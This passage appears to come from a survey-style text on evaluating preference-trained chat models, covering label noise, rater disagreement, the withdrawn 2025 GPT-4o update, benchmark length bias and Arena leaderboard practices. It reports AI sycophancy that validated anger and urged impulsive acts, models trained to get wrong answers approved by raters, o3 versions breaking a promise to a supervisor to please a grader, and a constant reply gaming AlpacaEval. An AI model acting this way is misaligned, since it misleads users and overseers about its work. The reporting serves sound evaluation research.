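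Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n, drawing up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers, so the test did not measure what people would prefer. With half the labels reversed, best-of-n did no better than picking an answer at random, even though the score that the corrupted model gave the chosen answers kept rising with n.

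Both parts of this result are expected. Reversing half the labels at random makes each label as likely to be wrong as right, and the highest of 64 scores will exceed a typical score whatever the scores measure. This much corruption would also be noticed, because accuracy falls to chance. The one pattern in the corrupted model's scores was that longer answers tended to rank higher.

Non-random errors can do more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the models learned almost nothing useful, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. Raters are least sure about close pairs, but an unsure rater would still get about half of them right by chance. Wu reversed them all, so this test is harsher than real labeling.

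### Unstable choices and real disagreement

Asking raters the same question twice can show whether they are divided or indifferent, which the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish. Suppose half of all raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time. They would repeat their own choices 82% of the time but agree with a randomly chosen rater 50% of the time. If every rater chose at random, both figures would be 50%.

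If groups disagree, a developer could train different models for different users, but if individuals have no preference, personalization would only fit noise. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that the field often assumes preferences are stable, universal and objective. Each assumption can fail on its own, and PRISM mainly tests whether preferences are universal.

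The ranking of models in PRISM depended on who scored them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, a Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 participants also gave different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in their scores.

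No model satisfied a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among four, compared with 25% by chance. Unstable scores would keep that figure below 100% even if everyone had the same tastes. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose the model for everyone, average satisfaction was no lower than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

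Raters' backgrounds explain a little of the disagreement about harm. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Ghafouri and colleagues found no traits that usefully predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so screening raters by background would not remove the inconsistency.

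### The cost of checking

Few preference datasets contain the repeated questions needed to measure any of this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add 500 labels and cost $250.

That would be enough to estimate the stability of the whole dataset to within about four percentage points, but estimates for individual raters would be much less precise. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even with 20, someone who truly repeats 70% of their choices could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. A rater would also have to label at least 300 items for 5% of them to equal 15 repeats.

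Varying the wording requires no extra labels if different raters see different versions. It takes a few hours of careful writing, because a version that adds or removes a requirement is a different question. Showing both versions to some of the same raters gives a cleaner test, but would add about 200 labels in the same project.

Wu and *LLMAdBench* both randomized which answer appeared first, which requires no extra ratings. Randomizing keeps a habit of choosing the left-hand answer from favoring one model, but it doesn't measure the habit. Measuring it requires showing raters some of the same pairs in both orders, which a developer could do by reversing the order in half of the repeats already planned.

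Money spent on repeats could have bought labels on new pairs, but the loss is probably small. Under the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, training on 19,000 comparisons instead of 20,000 would reduce the gain in reward by about 0.3%.

None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, because that rater would answer consistently. To find such misunderstandings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters and comparing how different groups respond to the same items. They also recommend having raters repeat 20% to 30% of their items after a week or two, and they estimate that the full set of checks would raise the cost of labeling by at least half.

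## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Raters can consistently prefer a bad answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, which had 500 million weekly users. Users in a trial had liked the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published no controlled comparison, so most of the evidence about what causes sycophancy comes from other experiments.

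### From release to withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. To limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

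OpenAI gave a short explanation on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and a longer one on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treated this as a safety concern and said it had been slow to recognize how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

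### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what that main reward was.

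A thumbs-up provides different information from the labels in most earlier experiments. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to other people's prompts and had written instructions about what to value. A ChatGPT user rates a single answer to their own question and may enjoy being told they were right.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The reweighting formula for the best policy shows how such changes can combine. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, the combined reward favors the frank one by 0.3, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the frank answer 95% of the time. A change that moves the reward by 0.15 toward flattery lowers this to 82%, which a developer might overlook. Three such changes together lower it to 18%.

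Those numbers are invented. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that test mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The update generally did well on these. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Neither the evaluations nor the A/B test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

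The A/B test was also weak because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. As in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, the test therefore measured what the training had rewarded. A test with real people still has this problem if it collects the same kind of feedback as the training did.

OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good test results and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call."

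OpenAI's decision to release the model despite its testers' unease was less careless than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that it can be very hard to tell exactly what is off about a model, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. The testers were right this time, but one case is little evidence of how often their unease is justified. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI knew of a specific risk and released the model without testing for it.

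OpenAI then said it would let problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, block future releases even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and list known limitations when it announced updates. It planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release, but this could repeat the mistake if it only asks volunteers whether they like the model.

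### Whether preference data rewards agreement

Researchers had warned of this problem before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer.

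The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each α measures how much that feature matters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

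No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can enlarge even a small bias. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With β = 0.1, the best policy would choose the agreeable reply 11 times as often as an otherwise equal one that started with the same probability.

The effects of actual training were less clear-cut. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback on users' writing and repeated more of their mistakes. But an earlier model repeated fewer mistakes, and changed its answers to match users' beliefs less often, under best-of-n sampling with the same reward model. Claude 2 also showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Because the sycophancy persisted through training, Sharma and colleagues argued that the reward model did not strongly penalize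 it.

Another test used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply agreeing with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

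These workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so their mistakes show how hard the replies were to check rather than a liking for agreement. A ChatGPT user clicking thumbs-up may both have trouble checking a reply and like being agreed with. The experiment probably exaggerates how often ordinary training presents such a choice, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

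### Approval compared with correct answers

To separate approval from correctness, an experiment needs tasks where the researchers can already tell which answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. The first was to answer a question about a passage, given two possible answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Several people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct. The second task was to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every available test, 34 on average.

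The researchers trained small models with PPO and hired people to judge output from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which answer about a passage was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced the output.

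For the passages, the researchers trained with two reward models. One had learned from judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the reward came from each problem's two easiest tests rather than from human labels. These tests stood in for the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study.

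| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so approval rose mostly because raters accepted more wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, raters judged correctness less accurately than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training.

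The human judgments are real, but the policy was trained in an unusual way. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the study's code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o estimated that at least 86% of the questions couldn't be answered from the text that remained. The reward models never received the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize it, so training could reward little except how good an answer sounded.

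Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's group defended the missing text as realistic, since human raters often can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many raters, but Wen's group didn't mention the restriction in their paper and presented the training as standard practice.

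The corrected experiment makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. It doesn't show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues didn't have people judge the new answers, and a model can be right more often and still be more convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original study remains good evidence that a model can fool people when it is trained against a reward that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

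### What an answer key can detect

A preference test records approval, which combines three quantities:

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Approval can rise because c rises, which is an improvement, or because f rises, which is a change for the worse. The table gives an invented example of each.

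| | Correct (c) | Correct answers approved (t) | Wrong answers approved (f) | Approval | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| More correct answers | 70% | 80% | 45% | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| More convincing wrong answers | 50% | 80% | 59% | 69.5% | 39.5% |

Both trained models gain seven points of approval, so adding more raters would not tell them apart, but checking their answers against an answer key would. The same issue was central to the dispute over Wen's experiment. The reward rose during training in both the original setup and the corrected one, and only the answer key showed that accuracy had improved in just one of them.

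People can supply an answer key, as long as it doesn't come from the judgments under test. For the passages, readers with unlimited time supplied it. This is expensive, and for many requests no such key exists. For example, OpenAI could not have used a list of correct replies to determine how warmly GPT-4o should respond to a user's business plan.

Researchers can still test for some kinds of flattery by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same argument, poem or mathematical solution when the user said they had written it and when the user said they hadn't. The text is the same either way, so a more positive response to the supposed author shows a bias, even if nobody knows what the right response would be. But a model that praises everyone equally would pass this test.

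Such tests measure what the model does, not how it affects people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the research and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but no evaluation of how people perceive it. This gap is serious because the harms OpenAI described, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, depend on how users respond. OpenAI's A/B test involved users, but measured little beyond whether they liked the model and kept using it.

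### Pretraining, imitation or preferences

Models may learn sycophancy from sources other than human preferences, such as text in which people defer to one another or the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from different stages of training, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

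They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often the answer changed, which mixes how strongly the suggestion influences the model with how confident the model was beforehand. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The lead is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested one. A suggestion with a push of 1.5 will change the answer of a model with a lead of 1 but not that of a model with a lead of 4, although it influences both equally. Training after pretraining made the leads two to twenty times larger. A model may therefore change its answers less often after this training without having become less suggestible.

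Every pretrained model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and generally more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training barely changed this pattern, so this kind of deference seems to come from pretraining.

The models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but the trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Trained models chose a wrong alternative in 61% to 100% of cases when the user named it after they had answered, and in 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

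This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training with DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it increased at each stage. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce it, depending on the data and the rest of the training. This fits OpenAI's statement that its main reward had been restraining sycophancy. But Yao and colleagues studied small models and single-letter answers, so their results may not carry over to the emotional validation that GPT-4o's users received.

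Some of GPT-4o's tendency to agree may come from pretraining, but pretraining is a poor explanation for a sudden change between two versions, since OpenAI describes these updates as new rounds of training applied to a pretrained model. The added feedback is a more likely cause, alone or combined with the other changes, but only a comparison of training with and without it could show whether it was.

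In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This is compatible with its later explanation, since people usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading an answer. Measuring satisfaction later would help if users come to regret advice they liked at first. But it would still measure approval, so it would miss bad advice that users never discover was wrong.

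### Following the grader against the user

The people who use ChatGPT also give the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so pleasing the user and earning the reward are nearly the same thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied what happens when the two conflict. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

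They trained two copies of each version to hold opposite beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores answers during training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents which stated, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that users preferred double ones. They trained the other on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy then used single quotation marks and the second used double ones, both were following the grader. The researchers repeated this for three points of coding style and for conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law.

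Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. Højmark and colleagues had first checked their method on models trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that model. If the method is biased toward the grader, the increase between versions is still better evidence than the level in any one version.

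Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
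|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results show a limit of testing with an independent standard. A developer who tested only the late version that believed its grader wanted honesty would have found broken promises in 9% of trials, with no sign that the figure depended on that belief. The results are not evidence about human raters, since the documents described an automatic code grader, and these versions lacked the safety training that a released model would have. They also do not show that GPT-4o flattered people because it had learned to think about its reward, since a simple habit of agreeing would produce the same answers.

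## AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena as tests of chat models

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update went wrong partly because it measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two public tests that many papers on RLHF have relied on, can go wrong in a similar way. A language model picks the better of two answers in AlpacaEval, and visitors to a website do so in Chatbot Arena.

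### A judge that prefers long answers

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 prompts, typical of what people asked a public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford University. The model under test and a baseline model both answer every prompt. An LLM judge then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

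AlpacaEval is fast and cheap. *RainbowPO* (2024), a preference-training paper that uses it, notes that the benchmark's creators validated it against 20,000 human judgments. They randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit that preference much further than with human raters.

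Dubois and colleagues showed how much answer length can affect AlpacaEval scores by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Many RLHF papers report improvements much smaller than the difference between those two win rates.

### How much of the improvement was length

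RLHF often makes answers longer, so a judge that favors longer answers could credit it with improvements that people wouldn't see. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7B Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has artificially generated dialogue.

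They first sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They then trained new policies with no learned reward model at all, using

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

If the target is 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, regardless of content. The win rates below are measured against the starting policy, using OpenAI models to imitate human raters.

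| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on a reward for length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model learned from preferences. The judge's bias toward long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text but a lower win rate than training on the length reward. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add useful detail to reach the target length.

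The experiment casts the most doubt on the reward models. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. These were small models trained on public data in 2023, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The share of the improvement due to length also varies. It was about a third in the 2020 summary experiment, where people did the judging.

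### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They predict each of the judge's verdicts with the formula

P(model preferred to baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here θ measures the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much extra length helps this model. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little over a long one. The last term adjusts for prompts that are hard for the baseline, where γ is the prompt's difficulty and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model.

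The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate γ for every prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Fit θ, φ and ψ to the judge's verdicts on the model under test.
3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the probability for each prompt.
4. Average the 805 new probabilities.

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the prompt is of average difficulty (γ = 0), and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the formula gives a 59% probability, σ(0.36), that the judge will prefer the model's answer. Without the length term, the probability would be 40%, σ(−0.4).

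With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1's still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, compared with 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length moved the corrected win rate of an 8B Llama 3 model between 23% and 29%.

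The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. Many proprietary models, which write shorter answers, rose. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had benefited from the judge's bias. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

That correlation gives only limited support for using AlpacaEval in RLHF papers. The leaderboard includes models that win anywhere from 2% to half of their comparisons, and even a rough measure can rank models that different. An RLHF paper usually compares versions of one model that differ only in how they were trained. With 805 prompts, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points either way, and the judge's biases may not affect both versions equally.

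### A constant reply with the highest score

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested AlpacaEval with a program that gave the same text in reply to every prompt. The text answered none of the prompts, but its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The length correction inflated the score, which was 76.9% without it, because the text was short. Similar replies scored near or above the best models on two other tests that used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

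Zheng and colleagues designed the text to confuse the judge. Replies that merely contained self-praise or a request to win scored below 1%. The result therefore doesn't suggest that ordinary models owe their scores to such tricks, but it does show that a record score on AlpacaEval doesn't prove even minimal quality. Anyone who read the winning answers would have seen the problem at once.

### From anonymous votes to ratings

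Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Arena said it had more than 5 million users a month at the time. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

A model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Two models can then be compared even if they have never met, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. The site reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings:

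P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

If model A is rated 1,300 and model B is rated 1,200, the exponent is (1,200 − 1,300)/400, or −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, A should win 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%, of their matches, counting a tie as half a win. A gap of 11 points corresponds to 51.6%, so when models near the top of the leaderboard are separated by only a few points, voters favor the higher-rated one only slightly more often.

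Chatbot Arena, where real users ask their own questions and vote on the answers, is a better test of an assistant than AlpacaEval, which uses 805 fixed prompts and one judge. But voters may still reward style or confidence over accuracy, since few will check a long answer. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" for this reason. AlpacaEval's close correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that its judge ranks models much as the voters do, but this agreement may partly reflect superficial tastes they share.

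### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels and published only the result they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

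Submitting several models and reporting only the highest rating is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Every rating contains random error, so the highest of several is likely to be too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

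Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies, about 20 points each, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two ratings benefits from this kind of random difference.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

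A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for versions of equal quality. With n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. Ties reduce this bias somewhat. New votes collected after the release would remove it, as Arena says.

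New votes won't remove the advantage if the versions really differ. A company that tests 27 versions can find the one whose style Arena's voters like best, and that version will keep its higher rating. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether developers benefit depends on whether Arena's voters want the same things as the model's users, which can't be determined from the leaderboard.

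### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives a company more prompts from Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received a combined 29.7%. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from its matches.

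Arena disputed the estimate that about 9% went to open models, putting the share at 40.9%. The difference was mostly one of definition. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful Arena data was for training by varying its share of a model's fine-tuning mixture. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so Arena was right to say that the experiment did not measure a gain on its own leaderboard. The result still suggests that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

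Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena began selling evaluation services to AI developers in September 2025.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's matches, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policy.

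Readers can infer little about one version of a model from the rating of another version that had different preference training. Because the rating measures only votes, it also can't show what a model lost by being customized to please voters.

Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a rating published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the votes came from anonymous testing, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. Companies may still test several versions privately, and Arena shares the conversations with them. The rules address ratings inflated by luck and models swapped at release, but companies can still tailor a model to Arena's voters.

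### How well LLM judges agree with people

How reliable a judge is depends heavily on the judge, the task and what one asks it to do. Averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels a judge's random errors, so it may rank models well even if it is often wrong about individual answers. Similarly, GPT-4o ranked models well in the PRISM-X experiment but often failed to identify a given person's favorite.

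Developers sometimes check a judge by asking it the same question again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine people's scores (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen). Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

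The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the poor match. Repeating questions showed that the judges made few random errors and instead made the same mistakes each time.

The experiment was narrow, because a tiny GPT-2 model wrote all the answers and much stronger judges now exist. Tiwari also cites a larger 2025 study of 20 language tasks by Bavaresco and colleagues, which found that agreement with people varied substantially by model and task. A judge that works well for one task therefore needs a new check against human judgments before being used for another.

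Greater ability has not stopped models from favoring their own output. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Earlier judges had shown a milder form of this bias. In the 2024 AlpacaEval data, Claude 3 Opus's win rate was 8 points above Mistral Large's when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 15 points above when Claude was the judge, and 2 points above when Mistral Large was. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order.

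### One model family as teacher and examiner

These biases matter most if the same family of models also provided the training labels. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many preference-training papers, contains ratings by GPT-4, and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. A policy trained on UltraFeedback can therefore score higher on AlpacaEval by learning GPT-4's preferences.

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus a bonus for features the judge favors, and that training on the judge's labels raises the average quality by 0.1 and the average bonus by 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same judge would prefer the trained model in about 60% of comparisons (σ(0.4) = 0.60). People who don't share the judge's bias would prefer it in only 52.5%, and a judge from another model family that shared half of the bias would prefer it in 56%.

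These numbers are invented, but in the *AlpacaFarm* experiment, simulated raters did score a gain that people did not see. Changing the judge helps only to the extent that the two model families have different biases. Length control removes one shared bias but leaves others, such as a preference for lists or a confident tone. A larger test set makes the win rate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

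### Tests in 2026

Some papers on preference training still have this problem. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment on training with fewer labels used the same simulated rater for training and testing. Other 2026 papers added partial checks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also used benchmarks with known answers, and Galatolo and Beloucif had people check some of their LLM judge's comparisons.

Developers of commercial models increasingly report whether a model can complete a task. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If a program can check the finished task, the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But such a test avoids the circularity by measuring something different, so it can't show whether preference training made an explanation clearer or advice more useful.

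Some tests of office work instead grade each result against a list of requirements. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model met every requirement on only 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase. Graders have less room for personal taste when they check a detailed list than when they choose the better of two answers. A language model used as the grader may still score work that resembles its own too highly.

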